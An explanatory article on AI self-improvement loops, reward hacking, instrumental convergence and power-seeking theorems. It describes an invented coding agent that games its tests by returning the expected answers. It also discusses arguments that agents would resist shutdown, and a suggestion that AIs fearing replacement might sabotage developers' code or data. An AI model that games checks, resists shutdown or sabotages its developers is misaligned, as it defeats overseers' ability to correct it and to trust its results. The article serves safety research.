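# Self-improvement on a fixed objective: capability gains, instrumental goals and safety

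## What self-improvement on a fixed objective means

Self-improvement on a fixed objective is a process in which an AI system changes over many rounds to do better by a goal or scoring rule that stays the same. One example is a chess program that plays against itself for a week with winning as its only objective. Another is a programming assistant that rewrites its own tools to pass more tests.

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that such a feedback process can run through people, AI agents and automated tests together, and doesn't require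 one program to edit its own code. Engineers now routinely build parts of this process. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers on self-improving systems from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026 alone.

### Agents, objectives and scores

An agent, in the broadest sense, is anything that takes actions towards a goal. In current practice, it is usually a language model running in a loop. The system observes its situation, chooses an action such as running a piece of code, observes the result, and repeats this until it meets a stopping condition. A model that answers a single question and halts is not an agent in this narrower sense. The code around the model, which controls its search, memory, tools and checks, is called the harness.

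The designers of an agent have a true objective for it, such as producing computer programs that work. They can rarely measure all of that objective, because a program may fail next year on an input that nobody thought of. So they choose a measurable stand-in, called the proxy score, such as the share of tests that the program passes. The two usually rise together, which is why the designers chose the proxy, but an agent can also raise the proxy score in a way that does not serve the true objective. This is called reward hacking. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a simple example in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A chess robot will have some internal register that counts the games it has won. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, a sub-program can increase the number without the robot playing chess.

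Reinforcement learning is a standard way of making an agent practise. The agent acts, a reward function turns the outcome into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. For a model that is learning to program, the reward might be 1 when the code passes its tests and 0 when it doesn't. After many thousands of attempts, the model's code passes more often. In the standard form of the method, the reward function and the learning rule stay the same throughout.

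### One turn of the loop

A self-improvement loop repeatedly proposes a changed version of the agent, tests it, and keeps or discards it. The version the loop currently keeps is called the incumbent. The procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change is called the gate.

The gate has a harder job than it may seem. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, write J for the average score that a version of the agent would earn over the whole range of tasks it might meet. A candidate deserves to replace the incumbent when

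Δ = J(candidate) − J(incumbent)

is greater than zero. But nobody can run the agent on every possible task, so the gate has to estimate Δ from a sample. The simplest rule, a "greedy" gate, accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent on a fixed set of validation tasks. This rule admits bad changes for two reasons. On a finite sample a worse candidate will sometimes score higher by luck. And if the loop reuses the same tasks round after round, feedback from those tasks shapes the later proposals, which then fit those particular tasks better than they fit the rest.

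The resulting errors can be common. Gao and colleagues ran loops with two language models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. On average, about 46% of the changes that the greedy gate accepted brought no real gain. These errors also last, because the accepted version becomes the new incumbent and the next proposals start from it.

People can take part at any of the three steps. In most of the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed, the judging is automatic and people audit the outcome. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that 69% of 45 systems closed their loop against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite, an answer key or a numeric objective. Fixed objectives are common, then, at least partly because they make the gate easy to automate.

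### What the loop can change, and when it is recursive

A loop can change four things: the model's weights, the harness code, the stored memory or skills, and the procedure that makes the changes.

Weights are the oldest target of self-improvement. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) describe a long period in which training optimized the weights while people set nearly everything else, including the data, the objective and the architecture. A change to the weights can affect anything the model does, and an engineer cannot tell how its behavior has changed by reading the new values.

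Harness code is easier to inspect because it is text, and the agent can often edit it itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which *Dalek* (2026) describes, a coding agent edits its own code repository to produce descendants, and the system tests each one on programming benchmarks before choosing the parents of the next generation.

Memory and skills accumulate as the agent works. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, turns its experience into reusable skills. Some researchers count memory as part of the harness, but it can grow during ordinary use without a human or machine editing the agent's code. For a self-improvement loop, the change must persist. If an agent corrects a draft but forgets the correction when the task ends, the next version of the agent is no better. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) classes such a revision as local improvement.

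The remaining target is the procedure that proposes, tests and selects changes. Recursive self-improvement differs from practice because it improves this procedure as well as the agent, and the improved agent then produces the next improvement.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The loop could add an instruction to the agent's prompt to run the tests before submitting, which only improves how the agent does its job. It could instead change the rule for choosing training examples, so that the agent trains on more cases in which it missed a test and later corrected the error. The agent then learns better. Finally, the loop could revise the procedure for changing such rules, so that it searches over several candidate rules instead of adjusting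 the rule directly from a count of failures. If that revision passes its own trial, every later round of rule-changing will use it.

Pu and colleagues keep the task, acceptance criteria and budget the same in all three cases. Recursion is therefore compatible with a fixed objective. The improver may change completely while the designers' definition of "better" stays the same.

An agent has improved if its score is higher than before, which *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) writes as J(L′) > J(L), where L is the old learner and L′ the new one. To test whether the improver has improved, one gives the old procedure P and the new procedure P′ the same starting learner and the same resources, then compares the learners they produce. A rising score over successive rounds shows only that the agent has improved, because an unchanged training procedure can also keep raising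 the score while the learner still has more to learn from it.

Researchers disagree about how much must change for self-improvement to count as "recursive". *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses a broad test: whether a change that the loop keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. A coding agent that edits its own code can pass, since the edited agent makes the next edit. Pu and colleagues also require that the mechanism for revising the learning process is itself revised and then used again. Few systems meet this stricter test because, according to *MetaRSI / RSI2*, the part that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program. People can therefore agree on what a system does but disagree about whether it is recursive. Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish loops with a fixed external evaluator from open-ended loops that also rewrite their own criteria,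 and only the former have a fixed objective.

### Three rounds of an invented example

In this invented example, a coding agent repairs faulty programs. Its developers want repairs that work (the true objective), and they score the agent by the percentage of 5,000 faulty programs that pass their tests after repair. The agent can read these tests, and a greedy gate accepts or rejects changes based on this visible score. The developers also run a held-out evaluation on a second set of 5,000 programs, whose tests the agent never sees, and they do not use the results to choose between versions.

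| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible score | 60 | 70 | 78 | 84 |
| Held-out score | 58 | 66 | 70 | 67 |
| Gap | 2 | 4 | 8 | 17 |

In round 1 the agent changes its harness so that it runs each program after every edit. The visible score goes up by 10 points and the held-out score by 8. The gain is real, and most of it carries over to programs that were not used in the selection.

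In round 2 the agent writes itself a file of notes on common faults. The visible score rises by 8 points, but the held-out score rises by only 4. Gains are diminishing, perhaps because the easy faults are gone, and about half of the visible gain belongs to the particular programs in the visible set. Some of the notes concern quirks of those programs and help with nothing else. (This is ordinary overfitting. Nobody needs to suppose that the agent was up to anything.)

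In round 3 the agent adds a rule to its harness that makes the program return whatever answers the tests expect when a repair fails. The visible score rises to 84, and the gate accepts the change. But the held-out score falls to 67, because the agent cannot look up the expected answers for the held-out programs and guesses at them in cases where it would earlier have kept debugging. This is reward hacking, but someone who saw only the top row of the table would mistake it for slowing but real progress.

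Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches for a higher score. It can be measured by the number of attempts, the number of training steps or the distance from the starting model. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy score rises while the true objective falls. The example reaches this stage in round 3, if the held-out score is a fair guide to whether the programs work. There is some mathematical work on how quickly the proxy score and the true objective diverge as optimisation pressure increases.

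A drop in the held-out score does not by itself prove hacking. With 100 held-out programs instead of 5,000, a fall of three points would be only three programs, which could easily be luck. The developers would have to read the new rule to identify the cause. A rising held-out score does not rule out hacking either. If the agent had found a way to tamper with the software that runs the tests, its scores on both sets would have gone up. The held-out score is also a proxy. It is a better one because the developers have not yet used it to accept or reject versions, and it would lose that advantage if they did.

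### Goals, and the two questions

So far "objective" has meant a score that somebody applies to an agent from outside, but much of the older literature is about goals that the agent itself has. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because doing so helps it achieve a final goal, as a traveller wants a ticket only in order to arrive. In *The Basic AI Drives* (posted in 2007 and published in 2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems, even ones with harmless-looking goals, would show certain common "drives", including self-improvement, unless their designers took care. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, because some things are useful for almost any end.

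Developers can select an agent for its test results over a thousand rounds without the agent acquiring high test results as its final goal. Selection favours whatever behaviour earned the score, and that behaviour could come from several different goals, or from nothing much like a goal. An argument about what a goal-directed agent has reason to do therefore applies to the product of a loop only if that product is a goal-directed agent.

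The first question about any such loop is whether narrow improvement yields general capability. The agent in the example might learn only to repair programs, or it might become better at planning, at research, or at improving agents. In the last case, each gain could help it make further gains. The second question is whether narrow improvement makes the agent less safe. The agent might carry the habit of cheating into other work, lose restraints that earlier training had given it, or come to treat staying in operation as a means to a higher score. The two questions can have different answers, because an agent could gain no general ability and still learn to falsify its tests.

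Different kinds of evidence establish different things. A philosophical argument can show what an agent would have reason to do, given premises about its goals and situation, but not that anyone has built an agent that fits those premises. A proof makes the link between premises and conclusion exact, and a growth model calculates what follows from assumed rates, but both are only as good as their assumptions about the world. For example, Gao and colleagues prove that their own, more cautious gate keeps the share of bad updates below a chosen limit, provided that the bias from reusing test tasks is no larger than a value they assume. A controlled experiment can show that one thing caused another in the systems tested, at the scale tested, but not whether larger systems would behave the same way. Observation inside AI developers covers the most advanced systems and can show that something has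 happened, though seldom why, and outsiders learn only what the companies choose to publish.

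## The argument that almost any goal gives a reason to become more capable

Omohundro (2008) started from the premise that an agent that can predict the results of its actions can also predict the results of changing itself. The agent takes the actions it expects to serve its goals best, and it can alter its own software or hardware. Some alterations would ruin it, but a good one would help with everything it does afterwards, so even a small gain can be very valuable over a long future. The agent therefore has a reason to look for good alterations, and to study itself first if it doesn't understand its own workings well enough to find them. This reasoning doesn't depend on what the goal is, and Omohundro concluded that almost all AI systems would have drives towards self-knowledge and self-improvement.

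Designers could try to counteract these drives, but Omohundro doubted that simple prohibitions would be enough. In his talk, he imagined an AI that feels nauseous whenever it thinks about changing its source code. The AI would treat the nausea as another problem to solve. It might build a second program to do the forbidden computation, or add a layer of instructions on top of its code and rewrite only that layer. This argument works if the agent is averse only to editing its code, but an agent that did not want to become more capable by any route would have no reason to look for a workaround.

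Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return serves many of a person's ends, but people don't do it out of an urge. His instrumental convergence thesis is about what agents have reason to do, and from it he inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same instrumental goals. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no restriction on what its final goals can be. If that is right, we can't infer an agent's final goals from its intelligence, but we may still be able to predict some of its behavior.

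Bostrom included cognitive enhancement among these shared goals because an agent that reasons better will make better decisions, whatever it is trying to achieve. But he noted that an agent with access to reliable advice may have little need to be clever itself, and that intelligence and knowledge take time to acquire and space to store. He thought the case was strongest for an agent with open-ended goals that could become the first superintelligence and so gain a decisive advantage.

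### A model of when improvement pays

A small invented model shows how much depends on the circumstances. An agent has T rounds. In each round it either produces output or upgrades itself, and each upgrade raises its output rate by 10%. It starts at one unit per round and wants as much output as possible. If it spends the first k rounds on upgrades and the rest on production, it produces

1.1^k × (T − k).

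With 10 rounds, upgrading lowers total output. The agent produces 10 units if it starts work immediately and 9.9 if it upgrades once first. With 100 rounds, the best plan is to upgrade 89 or 90 times and then produce for the remaining rounds. That yields about 53,000 units, compared with 100 for an agent that never upgrades.

Both results follow from the same comparison. With m rounds left, one more upgrade followed by production gives 1.1 × (m − 1) units, and production without the upgrade gives m, so the upgrade is better whenever m is greater than 11. If each upgrade adds a fraction g instead of 10%, the threshold becomes 1 + 1/g. Upgrades of 1% are therefore worthwhile only with more than 101 rounds left, and an agent with 100 rounds should skip them.

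Now suppose that the agent wants 50 units and no more. With 100 rounds, it can produce them without upgrading in half the time available, so it has no reason to improve. Small changes to the problem restore that reason. If the agent has only 40 rounds, it must upgrade at least four times to reach 50 units. If it wants the 50 units as early as possible, it should upgrade 16 or 17 times, which lets it finish in round 27 instead of round 50.

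A modest goal can also create unlimited work if the agent wants to be certain of achieving it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), whose main argument comes later, the legal scholar Peter Salib describes a powerful AI with only one job, cleaning the dust from one room. The AI uses large amounts of resources to recheck its work because some chance of error always remains.

The last variation concerns the risk that an upgrade changes the agent's goal. Suppose that each upgrade carries a probability p that the upgraded agent abandons the goal and produces nothing that the original agent wanted. Each upgrade then multiplies expected output by 1.1 × (1 − p), which is less than 1 if p is above about 9.1%. Beyond that point no horizon is long enough for upgrading to pay. (With 100 rounds, it already stops paying at about 8%.)

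| Rounds | Gain per upgrade | Chance of losing the goal | Best number of upgrades | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 10% | 0 | 89 or 90 | about 53,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 10% | 5% per upgrade | 77 | about 680 |
| 100 | 10% | 10% per upgrade | 0 | 100 |

In the row with a 5% risk, an agent that upgrades 77 times has only about a 2% chance of still having its goal at the end. If it does, it produces about 35,000 units. Otherwise it produces nothing its original self would value. An agent that maximises expected output takes this gamble, but one that wanted to be fairly sure of producing something would stop much sooner or never start. So the reason to improve depends on the agent's attitude to risk as well as on its goal, its horizon and the size of the gains.

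The model also makes the ninetieth upgrade as easy as the first. Nothing in Omohundro's argument guarantees that.

### Counting goals: the theorem of Turner and colleagues

The model keeps the goal roughly the same and changes the circumstances. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues did the reverse in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). They took a situation and asked what most goals would favour in it. A small decision tree gives the idea:

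```
start ──┬── shut down ──── S
        │
        └── stay on ──┬─── A
                      └─── B
```

The agent can shut down, which leads to outcome S, or stay on and choose between outcomes A and B. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1, but we don't know which is worth what. In two of the six possible assignments, S is worth 3 and the agent does best to shut down. In the other four, A or B is worth 3 and it does best to stay on. If staying on led to a choice of nine outcomes instead of two, shutting down would be best in only a tenth of the assignments. Staying on is best more often because it gives the agent more outcomes to choose from, even if we don't assume that the agent values staying on for its own sake.

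Turner and colleagues defined the power of a position as the average, over possible goals, of how well an agent could do from there. In the tree, shutting down is worth 2 on average, while staying on is worth 2.67, because the agent can pick the better of A and B. The actual theorem deals with an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward R in each one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives their definition as

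Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the agent's current state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. V* is the total discounted reward the agent would collect by acting as well as possible from s, and E averages over the reward functions it might have. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward at s, because power concerns the future, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

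The proof compares two actions that lead to separate regions of the environment. Suppose every option the agent has after one action has a relabelled copy among its options after the other. Then, at any discount rate, at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards favour the action with more options as favour the one with fewer. Shutdown usually leaves fewer options, because a system that is off can only stay off. Turner and colleagues therefore argued that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

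### Tarsney on what power can predict

The philosopher Christian Tarsney links options to capability in a more general treatment, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He uses decision trees that contain choices and chance events and end in one of a fixed set of outcomes. At any point in a tree, the agent can bring about certain lotteries, each of which gives every outcome a probability. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

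Tarsney represents our ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome over another, gives every region of possible utility functions some chance, and excludes agents that are indifferent to everything. The agent then maximises expected utility. If one position offers all the lotteries that another offers and more, the agent is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries. If that position's set of lotteries extends the other's in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, because the agent can always shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

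Gains in knowledge and reasoning fit this definition. An agent that learns something new, or gets better at drawing conclusions from what it already knows, can still act as it would have before. So an improvement that uses up no resources never shrinks the set of lotteries and often enlarges it. Tarsney notes the connection to Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. This makes much of Omohundro's argument precise, but only for improvements that use up no resources.

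Real improvements require an agent to give up some options. In the T-round model, an agent that upgrades first can't produce a unit in round 1, while one that starts work at once can't produce 53,000 units by round 100. Neither set of possibilities contains the other, so we can't rank the two choices by inclusion.

One might hope to rank such cases with a cleverer measure of power. Tarsney proves that no measure can rank every pair of positions and also predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice that is easy to work through with four outcomes:

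- **Remove:** the agent deletes one outcome, and the other three each get a probability of 1/3.
- **Boost:** the agent raises one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three each get 1/6.

An agent that finds one outcome terrible (worth 0) and the rest fine (worth 1) should choose to remove, because it is then sure of a fine outcome. Boosting would leave it with a 1/6 chance of the terrible one. An agent that finds one outcome wonderful (worth 1) and the rest worthless (worth 0) should choose to boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of what it wants instead of 1/3. Which option confers more power therefore depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please, and someone who doesn't know the agent's goals doesn't know that either.

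Tarsney makes an exception for very large amounts of power. No expected-utility maximiser would prefer any other position to being able to bring about any outcome for certain, and being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is nearly as attractive. The prediction that agents will seek power is therefore strongest for an agent with a good chance of gaining that much. If future agents live among many others of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they want, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do. Tarsney's exception resembles Bostrom's special case of the first superintelligence, but it assumes nothing about the agent's goals except that they are drawn at random.

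### Useful to have, or rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that power, resources and the like would probably be useful to a superintelligent agent, but disputes that it follows that the agent will probably try to get them. He observes that a billion dollars would help him with many of his ends, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible should go straight to the shop, because stopping to enhance its own cognition would delay the milk.

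Gallow proves that for any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour each over the other. He concedes that this doesn't refute the convergence thesis, which concerns what is likely. So he draws the agent's desires at random and asks which choices become more probable. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and making choices that allow more choices later, but none towards survival, resources or cognitive enhancement. On his account, if we know nothing about an agent's desires, we should not think it more likely than not to make choices that promote its own cognitive enhancement.

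Much of the apparent conflict with Tarsney comes from the two comparing different things. Tarsney's clearest results compare positions where the better one includes everything in the other. Gallow considers decisions in which pursuing the improvement has consequences of its own, and an agent that might want anything might object to those consequences. Tarsney agrees that nearly all real choices involve such trade-offs.

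Gallow and Tarsney disagree more sharply about whether the clean results matter. Gallow argues that if "power" means an ability to pursue your ends at no cost, then it is useful only in the trivial way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that extends its options in every direction. The same definition covers survival, information and (with some idealisation) all-purpose resources such as money and computing power, so one argument supports several claims that earlier authors had made separately.

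Some defenders say that the costs of upgrading would rarely stop a superintelligence because they would be so small for it. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right, but the assumption may be reasonable for the agents that people actually build. Developers tend to choose scores for which more is always better, rather than drawing goals at random from everything an agent could want. An agent that really wanted a higher score would mind losing an hour very little if it had thousands of hours to recover it. The time horizon therefore matters more than Gallow's examples suggest. A coding agent that cares only about the bug in front of it is in the position of the model's ten-round agent, while one that cares about its success rate over the next year is closer to the hundred-round agent.

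### How far an agent would go

Thorstad refines the distinction into three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents are likely to do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

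An agent with several goals may decline to sacrifice all the others for one that is merely useful. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he wants his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even an agent that does seek power may want only a moderate amount.

Goal Pursuit is enough to argue that agents will become more capable, since an agent can look for upgrades without harming anybody. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit matters for safety, but Thorstad thinks that the theorem of Turner and colleagues gives it little support. The theorem is about keeping options open, which implies avoiding shutdown in many environments. But showing that an agent would disempower humanity to avoid shutdown requires knowing what other goals the agent has.

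Thorstad also doubts that counting options is a reliable way to reason about shutdown. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A defender of the argument can accept this, but then developers could make agents safe by building a Dreamland. Or the defender can say that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, which seems right. But then the count depends on which differences the agent cares about, and the argument assumes we don't know that.

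Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about an agent whose values weren't set at random from the fact that most ways of shuffling its values would make it avoid shutdown. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. If someone listed a hundred other crimes he might commit against her, nearly every shuffle of his values would favour some crime. It doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing didn't pick his values at random, and training doesn't pick an AI system's values at random either.

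This is a good objection to moving quickly from a claim about most possible goals to one about most agents we will build. It is weaker against Tarsney, who says he has given no reason to think that the goals of real agents are close to random. On his account, convergence is only one premise in the case for catastrophe. The others are that developers can't be confident of having removed a default tendency before they deploy an agent, and that a superhuman agent which values power would be dangerous. He adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about. Some agents might dislike seeking power for its own sake, but he argues that if we are ignorant of their goals, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking, so some overall tendency towards power could remain.

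Evidence about the values that training produces would settle the matter, and Thorstad offers a little. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The model could therefore recognise that the instruction left something out, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about how an agent behaves after long training towards a score. Tests on trained models provide more direct evidence.

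### Whether an agent would trust its successor

Bostrom's list contains a possible reason against self-improvement. An agent's future self will work for its present goals only if it still has them, so the agent has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals from changing. If an upgrade might alter those goals, this reason conflicts with the reason to self-improve, which is also on the list. Bostrom allows that an agent might sometimes have reason to change its final goals, for instance by adopting promise-keeping as one so that others could trust it.

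Salib builds his case on this conflict. People worry that a more capable AI might pursue different goals from theirs and defeat them. An AI considering whether to create a better AI should have the same worry. His first example is an AI that makes paper clips and trains a more capable successor. If it rewards the successor for the paper clips the successor itself makes, it has created a stronger competitor for metal.

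The AI could try to avoid this by giving its successor the same objective, or by retraining itself so that there is only one system. Salib argues that the difficulty remains, because an agent's actual goals can differ from the objective its designers trained it on. Suppose that training rewarded the first AI for making paper clips and it came to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same objective, discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the designers' measure but a disaster by the first AI's own values.

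Salib thinks the first AI could not copy its real goals into its successor with present methods, because those goals are spread over billions of parameters and nobody knows how to read them. Making exact copies of itself would preserve the goals, but if each copy wants to be the one bending metal, the copies are rivals. Faster hardware is a safer improvement, though he thinks a large change in speed alone might lead to new priorities.

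Whether an agent would hold back also depends on which abilities it acquires first. The relevant ones are recognising the danger, improving AI, and aligning the result with its own goals. Salib argues that they would arrive in that order because each is harder than the last. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. So he expects a roughly human-level AI to see the danger, stop, and work on alignment first. In May 2024 he predicted that progress would level off for a time at about that point, "at least if AIs have their way".

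In terms of the T-round model, Salib claims that p, the chance of losing the goal, is high. Even a high p may not rule out self-improvement, because the tolerable risk grows with the size of the gain. Over a long horizon, an agent that maximises expected output will accept a risk of up to about 9% for a 10% gain, up to 50% for a doubling and up to 90% for a tenfold gain. The agent could also reduce the loss from a bad successor by testing it before handing over, although a successor with different goals might behave well until the test was over.

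His argument is strongest for retraining. In a loop that edits only the harness, the agent keeps its weights and has less reason to expect its goals to change. It also matters whether an agent's goals refer to the agent itself. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case where they don't, in which two AIs have the same goal and the weaker one decides to destroy itself so that the stronger can take over.

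Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a third author reject the premise that a rational agent must protect its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has, because by the time the old goal suffers, the agent no longer holds it. If they are right, Salib's AI could retrain itself without being irrational. Gallow takes the opposite view, since one of the few biases he finds is towards keeping present desires. Proofs about self-modifying agents show that whether an agent would preserve its goal depends heavily on whether it judges a change by its old goal or its new one.

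Salib suggests that AIs afraid of being replaced might stop developers from building better ones by adding bugs to the developers' code, corrupting their data or producing illusory results. An AI that declined to improve itself out of this fear would still be working against its developers.

### When developers make the choice

Developers start most self-improvement loops, and the gate keeps what scores well, so these loops don't depend on the agent wanting to improve. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers the decision from the developers' side in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), and does not ask whether an agent would choose to improve itself. He does report that, as an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch and then to make it better. The system did both from short prompts, trying and evaluating a range of improvements,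 and showed none of the reluctance that Salib predicts. But the new model was far weaker than the system that made it, and so posed no threat to it.

Conitzer's main addition is a game in which two developers each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a developer a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of r to both. If both start, each has an expected payoff of 1 − 2r.

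Starting changes a developer's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other developer does. If r = 1/4, both should start, and both gain. If r = 3/4, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each still does better by starting, but both end up with −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if both held back. If r = 3/2, even a purely selfish developer does better by not starting.

The result changes if the damage doesn't add up, for example if recursive self-improvement either ruins everything or is harmless, no matter how many developers start it. With r = 3/2, a developer whose rival has already started gets −1/2 by joining in and −3/2 by holding back. If the rival holds back, it is better to hold back too. Both starting and neither starting are therefore stable outcomes, and the developers need to coordinate on the better one. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house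 that may be extremely flammable, where once one lights a candle, the other gains nothing by going without.

All of this depends on r, which Conitzer thinks nobody knows how to estimate. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they varied so much because people were imagining different things. Some imagined a stronger version of today's software, while others imagined AI that runs factories and acts directly in the physical world, or AI whose thinking people could not follow at all. Until there is some agreement on which of these to expect, developers can't tell whether their game has r = 1/4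 or r = 3/2.

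## Mathematical models of agents that rewrite themselves

Salib's AI holds back because it cannot tell what goals its successor would have. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that would avoid this risk. The program, called a Gödel machine, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility (typically the total reward it expects over the rest of its lifetime).

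### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms, which are statements it takes as given. They describe the hardware, the reward, the resources each computation uses, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the machine's initial code. Because the axioms describe its code, the machine can prove theorems about itself.

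The searcher looks for a rewriting program together with a proof that running it now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the program, which may replace everything, including the searcher. The proof uses the machine's current utility function, so even a change of goal would have to give higher expected utility under the old goal.

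Schmidhuber argued that such a machine would not get stuck by taking the first small gain it found. If the machine leaves its code unchanged, the searcher keeps running, so the value of waiting already includes any better rewrite the searcher might find later. If a rewrite would bring a small gain now but prevent a larger one next week, the theorem needed to justify it is false, and a machine whose axioms are true cannot prove it.

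Some of these proofs are easy. It may be simple to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the moment the change takes, and the machine can determine which choice has higher utility without calculating either utility. But most improvements that engineers care about are harder to prove worthwhile.

One obstacle is how long the search can take. The searcher tries small programs that write proofs, and the share of time it gives to each one shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the programming language has 10 instructions and the proof needs a program of 30 instructions, that program gets about one part in 10³⁰ of the time. Even if it needs only 1,000 steps to write the proof, the search takes around 10³³ steps, or some 30 million years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. This is consistent with Schmidhuber's claim that the search is "asymptotically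 optimal", because asymptotic optimality ignores constant factors, including the 10³⁰ here.

The axioms are probably a worse obstacle. To prove that a new prompt will help a coding agent, the machine would need axioms that imply how a network with billions of weights will respond to that prompt and which faulty programs people will bring to the agent. Nobody knows how to write such axioms. Even with unlimited computing time, the machine would miss some good rewrites, because Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

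In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber acknowledged that no practical implementation of the Gödel machine existed yet. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing coding agent described earlier, borrows the name but relies on benchmark tests instead of proofs.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Proof-based agents have a further difficulty when they build successors like themselves. Suppose agent A acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor B that follows the same rule. If A could work out in advance everything B would do, it would have little need for B. So A needs a general guarantee that whatever B proves to be safe really is safe. If B has the same axioms as A, A has to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

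Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. It implies that a consistent system can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. A can therefore approve any particular action of B's that A itself can prove safe, but it can't approve B's judgement in general. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. A related term, "tiling", describes an agent that makes similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn (LessWrong, *tiling agents*). A could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could only trust one with still weaker axioms, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

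The obstacle may apply only to agents that insist on proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. In the simplest, the agent chooses its whole policy at the start, meaning a rule that gives its action in every situation it might meet. They assume that the agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behaviour without it and does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

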